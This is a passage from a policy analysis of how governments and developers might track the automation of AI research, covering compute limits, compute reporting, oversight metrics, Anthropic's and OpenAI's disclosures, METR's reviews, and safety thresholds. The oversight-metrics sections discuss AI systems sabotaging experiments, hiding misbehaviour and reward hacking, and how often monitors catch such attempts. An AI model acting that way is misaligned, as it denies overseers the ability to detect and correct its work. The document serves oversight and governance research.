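Better chips cause a similar problem for registers. If a new accelerator is twice as fast, 5,000 of them can replace 10,000 old ones, and a register that only counts chips will show the company's compute falling by half when it hasn't changed. Recording each chip's peak speed would fix this, but it still wouldn't show how much of that speed the company gets in practice. A gain like the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's scheduling function would be equivalent to about 7,000 extra chips for a company with a million, and the register wouldn't show it.

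| Result of using AI | Operation count per model | Chip or data-centre register | Cloud customer checks | Reported split of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training kernel | No change | No change | Shorter rental for the same run | Less for training, unless the developer trains more |
| Better training method | Lower for the same capability | No change | Shorter rental for the same run | Less for training, unless the developer trains more |
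| Better scheduling | No change | No change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Faster chip | No change | Fewer chips for the same computing power | Fewer chips or a shorter rental | Little or no change |
| Agents that do research | Usually no change | Change only if the company adds chips | Change only if the company rents chips for them | More for experiments and internal inference |

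The AI tool that produces these gains may not appear in the operation counts either. AlphaEvolve uses existing Gemini models, so using it requires no new training run. A company could also fine-tune someone else's model to write kernels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The Commission, however, normally treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

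### How progress erodes a fixed limit

A limit on operations also covers less over time as algorithms improve. If a given capability takes *C*₀ operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, it falls to a limit *L* after this many years:

$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/L)}{\log g}$$

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model in later years. The middle column uses the estimate that efficiency triples every year. In the last column, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so efficiency triples every six months, or grows ninefold a year.

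| Years from now | Operations if efficiency triples yearly (10²⁵) | Operations if it grows ninefold yearly (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to train the model falls below California's limit after 2.1 years and below the European limit after 4.2. At the faster pace, both take half as long. AI tools that make training more efficient can therefore weaken the limits that governments might use to monitor them.

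How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If a government wants to know which companies lead, a fixed number can work for years, because the leaders keep using more compute. If it worries about a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, the erosion is serious, because the capability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to achieve. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

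Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that early rules focused on pre-training, while reinforcement learning and the computing used to run a model have since grown in importance. A model that gets more time to work on a problem can do better without extra training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That seems too strong for the EU's rule, which lets the Commission designate models below the limit, but it is a fair criticism of relying on a single number.

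### Small experiments and busy agents

Automated research consists largely of small experiments and of running models that already exist. Neither has to come near a training limit.

To measure how small the experiments can be, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-known open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so 10²⁶ operations would be enough to run them 2.5 million times. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

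Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or to the capacity of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of testing an idea at full scale, so the real totals were higher. But researchers under a cap would probably have found ways to test their ideas with less compute. The study covers only pre-training methods in open models. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold per year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Experiments may therefore become easier to detect, but it would still take 100 experiments of that size to equal one training run at California's limit.

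European rules deliberately leave many of these experiments out of the count. The Commission says that developers needn't include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, because it improves models only through "lessons learnt by humans". This makes sense for measuring the size of one model, but it excludes much of the work that a government tracking the automation of AI research would want to know about. The wording may also become outdated, because if an AI agent runs the experiment, interprets the result and changes the training code, it is unclear whether any human has learnt the lesson.

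Running agents can use as much compute as training a large model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported on its most-used internal platform, each process 100 tokens per second with a 500-billion-parameter model:

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 100 × 30,000 = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Over a year of continuous work, that comes to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost as much as training the example model. The model size and token rate are invented. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes a duty on inference. One exception to the usual count is that European developers must include the operations agents use to create training data that isn't public, even for samples the developers discard.

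### Reporting where the compute goes

A report on how a company divides its compute could show some of its use of AI for research. Chan and colleagues expect internal inference to grow relative to external deployment as AI does more of the research. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary growth, since a company with more customers also needs more chips. Companies already track their compute to control costs and plan training runs, so they should be able to produce these figures fairly easily. GovAI also wants developers to report how they allocate research spending.

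California lawmakers are considering a version of this in the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent checks, on the compute they use for reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

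Those categories may be too broad to show automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that for a separate cap in the bill, research and development includes training, experiments and running AI agents. If the monthly reports define it in the same way, a company could triple the share it gives to agents without changing the published figure, as in this invented example:

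| Use of compute | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 30% |
| Experiments | 15% | 15% |
| Internal agents | 5% | 15% |
| *Research and development in total* | *60%* | *60%* |
| Serving customers | 35% | 35% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 5% |

More detailed categories would solve this problem but create others. Chan and colleagues rate the information as highly sensitive, because competitors could use it to learn how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Companies might also classify the same work differently. A fall in agents' share of compute wouldn't necessarily mean less automation, since a more efficient model can do the same work with less compute.

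SB 27 would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for research and development. The cap would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained a model with over 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

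One objection is that a percentage cap favours companies with many customers. Suppose two developers each use 100,000 chips for research. The first has another 100,000 for customers and other work, while the second has only 20,000. Under a 60% cap, the first could carry on as before, because research takes half its chips. The second would have to cut its research to 72,000 chips or buy more chips for other purposes. The first could also expand its research just by adding customers.

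### Changing the limit or the count

Governments could also adjust operation limits as algorithms improve. EU law already requires the Commission to do this when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The limit is meant to "reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising or lowering it. Raising it would keep the focus on leading developers as they use more compute, while lowering it would keep covering the same capabilities as they require less compute.

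Lowering the limit would bring in many more developers. To keep up with a yearly tripling of efficiency, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ in four years. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, already objects to a proposed US limit of 10²⁵ because of the cost to small developers. Officials also don't know how fast to lower the limit. If efficiency grows 1.1-fold per year, the lowest estimate in Epoch AI's review, the compute needed to match today's leading models would take 24 years to fall below California's limit.

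According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a power from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covers. Instead, the state's technology department makes recommendations each year, and the legislature decides. That gives elected politicians control over the law's scope, but a bill can easily take a year to pass, and at the faster pace today's leading models would fall below the limit in about a year.

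*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that goes into a project and listing each part separately. This would include many experiments that the European method leaves out. But a single experiment can improve several later models, so it isn't obvious which model's total should include it. The principles also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, which could encourage companies to label ambiguous research as safety work.

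A much stricter option is to cap each developer's total computing. Barnett gives the example of 10²¹ operations per month, which is less than one H100-class chip can do in a month at 50% utilisation. Even under that cap, the transformer paper's experiments would have used only about 4% of one month's allowance. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably need to combine them with other measures.

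All these methods also depend on honest figures. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers the EU's rules, discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs and find undeclared ones. Combining a chip register with a report on the split would help. A company with 100,000 accelerators like those in the example could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at 50% utilisation. If its declared uses added up to only 1.2 × 10²⁷, an inspector could ask about the rest, which would be enough to train almost four models at California's limit. But the company might have averaged only 38% utilisation, and the inspector would need its internal records to check.

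## Measuring how far AI research is automated

Compute records can show that a company's AI agents are busy, but not what the agents achieve or whether anyone checks their work. To learn that, a government would need other *indicators*, which are quantities a company reports to show how automated its research is, how fast its AI is progressing, or how well people oversee the work.

The extent of automation, the pace of progress and the quality of oversight can move in different directions. A company could hand all its data cleaning to agents and progress no faster because its researchers were still waiting for chips. It could also speed up without automating anything, by buying more chips. Oversight might get worse while the other two increase. For example, engineers who used to read every change to the company's code could read only a quarter of the changes if AI multiplied the amount of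 code by eight and better tools doubled their reading speed.

Chan and colleagues call this kind of shortfall the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more work to check and staff who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It can also narrow the gap if AI makes fewer mistakes than people or helps people find them. So the level of automation alone doesn't show whether oversight is adequate.

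### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, grouped by collection method. Experimental metrics come from tests, survey metrics from asking staff, and operational metrics from records of daily work. Organisational metrics describe a company's staff, spending and rules.

| Group | Metric | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Automation, pace |
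| | 2. Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Automation, pace, oversight |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Oversight |
| | 4. Tests for sabotage, deception and reward hacking | Oversight |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Automation, pace |
| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Automation, pace, oversight |
| | 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight |
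| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Automation, oversight |
| | 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight |
| | 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Automation, pace, oversight |
| | 12. Division of compute | Automation |
| | 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Automation |
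| | 14. Actions AI may take with and without human approval | Automation, oversight |

Companies would do most of the work because they hold the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with data that is easy to collect, such as test scores, staff surveys, headcount, spending and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources. They could also write survey questions and time-tracking software for companies to use. Governments would set up systems for confidential reporting.

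### Testing research ability

Companies already publish many test results, partly to advertise their models. But most of the tests cover programming, and few cover how well a model chooses what to investigate.

Anthropic has tried to test that kind of judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model available in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

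Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the results don't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either number alone, but it is reliable only if one Claude model judged the others fairly.

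Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Records of daily work

Time records reflect actual practice more closely. For metric 8, software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, for example as writing code, designing an experiment, directing an AI assistant or reviewing its output. The company would report the average share of time researchers spend on each activity. A large shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. If reviewing time stayed flat while the agents' output grew, human oversight might not be keeping up.

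The software would miss work such as solving a problem on a walk, and it couldn't easily distinguish careful reading from skimming. Staff may also dislike it. Still, the information would be valuable because attention is already scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

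Under Metric 9, a company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, analyses and training logs, and record what kind of human review each one received. It would then note which ones turned out to have defects, how serious the defects were and how long they took to find.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 code changes. Of the 400 that people carefully reviewed, 8 proved faulty, as did 30 of the 600 that nobody reviewed. The defect rates are 2% and 5%, or 3.8% overall. If the next sample of 1,000 has the same two rates but people reviewed only 100 changes, the overall rate rises to 4.7%. The increase comes from the company checking less of the AI's work, even though the AI is no less reliable.

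The comparison can mislead if a company sends its riskiest changes for review, and it leaves out defects that nobody finds. It is also much harder to agree on what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis than in code. Chan and colleagues think this metric would take more effort than the others they recommend for tracking oversight.

Metric 10 counts real incidents in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, hide its misbehaviour or otherwise subvert the research. The count will be too low if some attempts succeed unnoticed, but metric 3 can help correct it. If a company's monitoring catches 80% of staged attempts and finds 20 real ones, the true number might be about 25. It could be much higher if AI systems that misbehave unprompted are better at hiding it than those told to misbehave.

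Anthropic has published some figures on its own monitoring, which are reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* ("Anthropic publishes data on automated AI R&D, putting pressure on OpenAI and other rivals to be transparent"), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (吕, 2026). In August 2026, automatic monitors checked more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect, and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Other monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most serious went to human reviewers. It is hard to know how well this monitoring works without an estimate of how many harmful actions it missed.

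### What developers publish

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can attribute to Claude. People wrote only some of the remaining lines, because other software generated the rest. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

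The same percentage of AI-written code can go with very different amounts of output. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a day. If Claude now writes 800 of those lines, its share is 80% and the team produces no more code than before. If people still write 1,000 lines and Claude adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but the team produces five times as much code. Even that wouldn't make research five times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that engineers might be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

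Anthropic's figure for AI research comes from a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates with people. At AL4, it leads, with Claude doing most of the task from start to finish while people set a high-level goal, supervise the work and make the final decision. In one example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and explains what it did.

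By August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

This doesn't give an acceleration factor either. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took no time, research would be 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because the AL4 tasks still take time and people still have to check them.

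The boundary between collaborating and leading is also subjective, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a tenth of the work is borderline and Anthropic has put half of it in AL4. For the same work, a company that put none of the borderline share in AL4 would report 21%, and one that put all of it there would report 31%.

OpenAI has reported that its research organisation had 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in September, according to *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026). One agent workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays, whether it makes a discovery or spends the whole time on a dead end. The ratio could even fall because the agents improved. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time and was given no extra work, the ratio would drop from 3.1 to 1.55.

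Wilmers and colleagues report that interactive agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. That ratio covers only interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers agents in its research organisation, and neither measures what the agents accomplished. The ratios therefore don't show that Anthropic gets twice as much work from its agents as OpenAI does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, contains a wider range of indicators. The input indicators include agent use, the cost of that use relative to human labour, and how researchers spend their time. The process indicators cover research activity and researchers' opinions of AI. The output indicators are lines of code changed, experiments, and scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of these, only the index directly measures whether the models are getting better, since a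 company can change more code and run more experiments without learning anything useful.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. If a company had only these two kinds of task, the agents' average success rate would be 52% with equal numbers of each and 68% with four checks for every coding task.

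Udinmwen also reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Metric 13 would capture this spending. If such a researcher cost the company $4,000 a day, computing would make up 85% of the combined cost. But if the price of running the agents halved, the share would fall to 74% with no change in the work. Headcount can also mislead, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over more of the routine work. A company could then automate a great deal while hiring more researchers. According to Wilmers and colleagues, junior posts now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, which total headcount would not show.

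### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that leaves no convenient record, but a poor one can be almost worthless. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

In its May review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

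The size of the sample matters most when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model couldn't replace a researcher. If 14% of the whole staff disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting 20 identical answers:

$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

So the survey is too small to rule out a minority of that size with confidence. With 130 people, the figure is only about 2%. In a small survey, adding one missing answer could also turn a unanimous result into a divided one.

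In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, 130 respondents from its research teams reported a median fourfold gain in output. A larger sample doesn't help if most people make the same mistake, and METR's 2025 trial had already shown that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant.

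Self-reports can also understate AI's effect. Chan and colleagues note that people may report smaller gains as they get used to AI and expect more from it. People may also stop counting a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. METR recommended larger samples, better framing and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning.

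According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which Anthropic had made public. Outsiders could not check such evidence even if the questions were better.

### Outside evaluators

For its assessment in the autumn of 2026, METR had much better access. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the material, which included data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, and test scores for unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research, and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

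In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

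Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how agents speed up research would help a competitor do the same. But readers can't judge whether every redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be some of the most useful evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating. Still, publishing everything might not have settled that question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

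An outside reader can improve on what a company tells the public, even with redactions. Anthropic put the gain from AI at less than a doubling in the public version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

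This small difference in wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published indicators. Their access to internal processes, systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

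Evaluators who work inside a company for months can follow an indicator as it changes, and the company will find it harder to prepare a flattering picture for them. Using several organisations should also bring in wider expertise. But the evaluators would have less power than the examiners regulators station inside banks, because they would depend on an agreement with the company they examine.

### Targets and definitions

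An indicator can become less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines of code they write, which is sensible, since anyone with a coding agent could produce thousands of useless lines. If a law put extra duties on companies with a large share of AL4 work, a company could add a quick human approval halfway through each AL4 task and classify the task as AL3. A company trying to impress investors might instead overstate its share of AL4 work.

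Companies can also choose which results to publish. Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong test scores voluntarily and perhaps to leave out weak ones. A company that publishes little may therefore have poor results, valuable secrets to protect, or no measurements.

Different definitions would be a problem even if every company were honest. One company might use "human review" to mean a detailed audit, while another uses it for a quick glance. 吕 reports that Anthropic itself thinks comparisons between companies need a common method and outside verification.

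Outsiders can use public results to measure some things without a company's permission, and no company can redact what they find. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years. But this calculation leaves out unreleased models and can't separate AI's contribution to the speedup from other causes.

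### Confidential reports and industry totals

Test results and staff surveys are usually safe to publish. Chan and colleagues identify four metrics that governments could collect confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Details of high-stakes decisions could reveal a company's strategy. Reports of subversion could embarrass the company and show attackers where its systems are weak, so a company that had to publish every incident might not look as hard for them.

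Publishing only totals protects companies' secrets poorly when there are few companies. If two companies report 40 incidents between them and one had 15, it knows that its rival had 25. With five companies, it would learn only the total for the other four. Averages can hide the company that matters most. If four companies used AI in 10% of their high-stakes decisions and a fifth used it in 60%, the average would be 20%. A government could also publish the highest figure without naming the company, though people in the industry might guess which one it is.

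METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar plan for risk assessments, in which METR would assess each company and combine the results into regular public reports on the whole industry. The plan would depend on the companies' cooperation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version of METR's assessment. A subpoena could show officials the redacted evidence, but only for one company and one period. To see whether automation was increasing across the industry, they would need the same figures from every leading developer at regular intervals.

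## Thresholds, laws and bills that respond to faster AI research

A company could report every month that AI leads more of its research without anyone having to act. To make an indicator binding, someone has to set a *threshold*, a measured level at which some action is required.

A threshold needs a quantity, a level, someone who decides when the quantity has reached that level, and a consequence. For a weight limit on a bridge, the quantity is the lorry's weight, the level is on the sign, an inspector with a scale decides whether the lorry is over the limit, and an overweight lorry has to turn back. If the sign just read "no very heavy lorries", or if drivers weighed their own lorries, the limit might still do some good, but nobody could rely on it.

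Most of the figures that companies publish about automated research aren't tied to a threshold that would trigger action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. They make the same criticism of the 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues, who don't say what value would mean automation had gone too far. Both companies' safety policies do set thresholds for AI research, but these use different quantities from the published metrics.

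### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, reached its second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's, the Frontier Safety Framework, reached its third in September 2025. All three policies are voluntary. OpenAI has two thresholds for AI research, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
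|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI's ability to replace research staff, or the rate of AI progress | AI's help to researchers (High). AI's research skill, or the time a new model generation takes (Critical) | The rate of AI progress, or AI's ability to do a research team's work |
| Level | Can replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past, or full automation of any AI research team at similar cost |
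| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |
| Consequence | Outside review if the risk report has major redactions, and delay in certain competitive situations | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

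The companies all treat faster progress as a warning sign, but their thresholds differ widely. If a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024, it would take 10 weeks at Anthropic's threshold and four at OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it has more freedom to decide that an acceleration isn't yet substantial.

OpenAI has the toughest consequence, a halt to development, but it applies very late. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model would already have to do AI research better than the best humans before the Critical threshold applied. It also objects that nobody can measure OpenAI's indicators properly and that the framework has an escape clause. (OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.)

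The post proposes a simpler rule. Development would stop when METR's estimate of the time horizon at 50% reliability passed two months, and an independent body would make the decision. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours. Reaching that from a time horizon of one 40-hour week would take about three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days.

This clearly improves who decides, and the level is at least a number. But METR would need test tasks that take people months to complete, and it already has trouble measuring the best models. A sceptic could also object that a long time horizon on well-specified tasks doesn't mean a model can run a research programme.

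### Anthropic's doubling rule

Anthropic has adopted several versions of its threshold for AI research, the first in October 2024. In February 2026, it described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean progress in AI, while others thought it could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in AI.

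Under the July version, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic finds a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. That requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI. The earlier rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models.
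- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, not from more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such growth in one year would multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9). If physical compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold to reach that total.

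Doubling researchers' speed, the other reading of the February version, would achieve far less. By the formula that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, it would make research and development about 1.46 times as fast if compute stayed the same. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow about fivefold in the year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow about 15-fold.

The July revision dealt with a harder question. What if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress doesn't speed up because something else is slowing it down? Anthropic decided that this doesn't count. The table gives three invented cases, with the earlier rate of progress set at 1:

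| Case | Progress without AI's help | AI multiplies it by | Actual progress | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other inputs grow as before | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes, if acceleration seems likely to continue |
| Chip supply grows more slowly | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| The company buys chips and hires much faster | 1.6 | 1.25 | 2.0 | Arguable |

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and in the second case the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. The threshold makes sense as a test for an intelligence explosion, but it works less well as a test of whether people still control the research. AI contributes just as much in the second case as in the first, and staff have just as much AI-written work to check. Progress could also jump as soon as the chip shortage ended.

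Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has rewritten the threshold frequently, which supports this and makes it harder to compare one year's judgement with the next.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was already becoming harder, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

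Anthropic's August risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before. The public version put the gain from AI at less than twofold. The confidential estimate was just below twofold, but according to Brinsa, the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low.

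The August statement doesn't use quite the same comparison as the July rule. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August comparison as one between research with AI and the same research without it. The July rule compares the actual pace of progress with an earlier pace, and Anthropic had revised it just a month before to distinguish the two comparisons. In the second case in the table, the August factor would be 2, but the threshold would not be crossed. If a company also gained a lot from extra chips, the factor could be below 2 even though the pace of progress had doubled.

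In its November review, METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The day after METR published the review, Cotra went further and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra relied on METR's public assessment and the text of the policy, and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The estimates had been changing quickly. According to Mowshowitz, about six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

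Nobody seems to think that models can yet replace the research staff, which is the other test. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR had the type of access the public gets and used some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

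The dispute is therefore about the doubling. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the required 2, but its confidence interval extends well past 2, so the true value could be on either side. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be. Models are probably just short of the threshold if the company goes by its best estimate, but they crossed it some time ago if a reasonable chance is enough.

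The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If its fastest sustained rate were 20% above the average, the acceleration would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, which is short of a doubling. But AI tools were already giving some help in 2025, and removing their contribution from the baseline would raise the figure.

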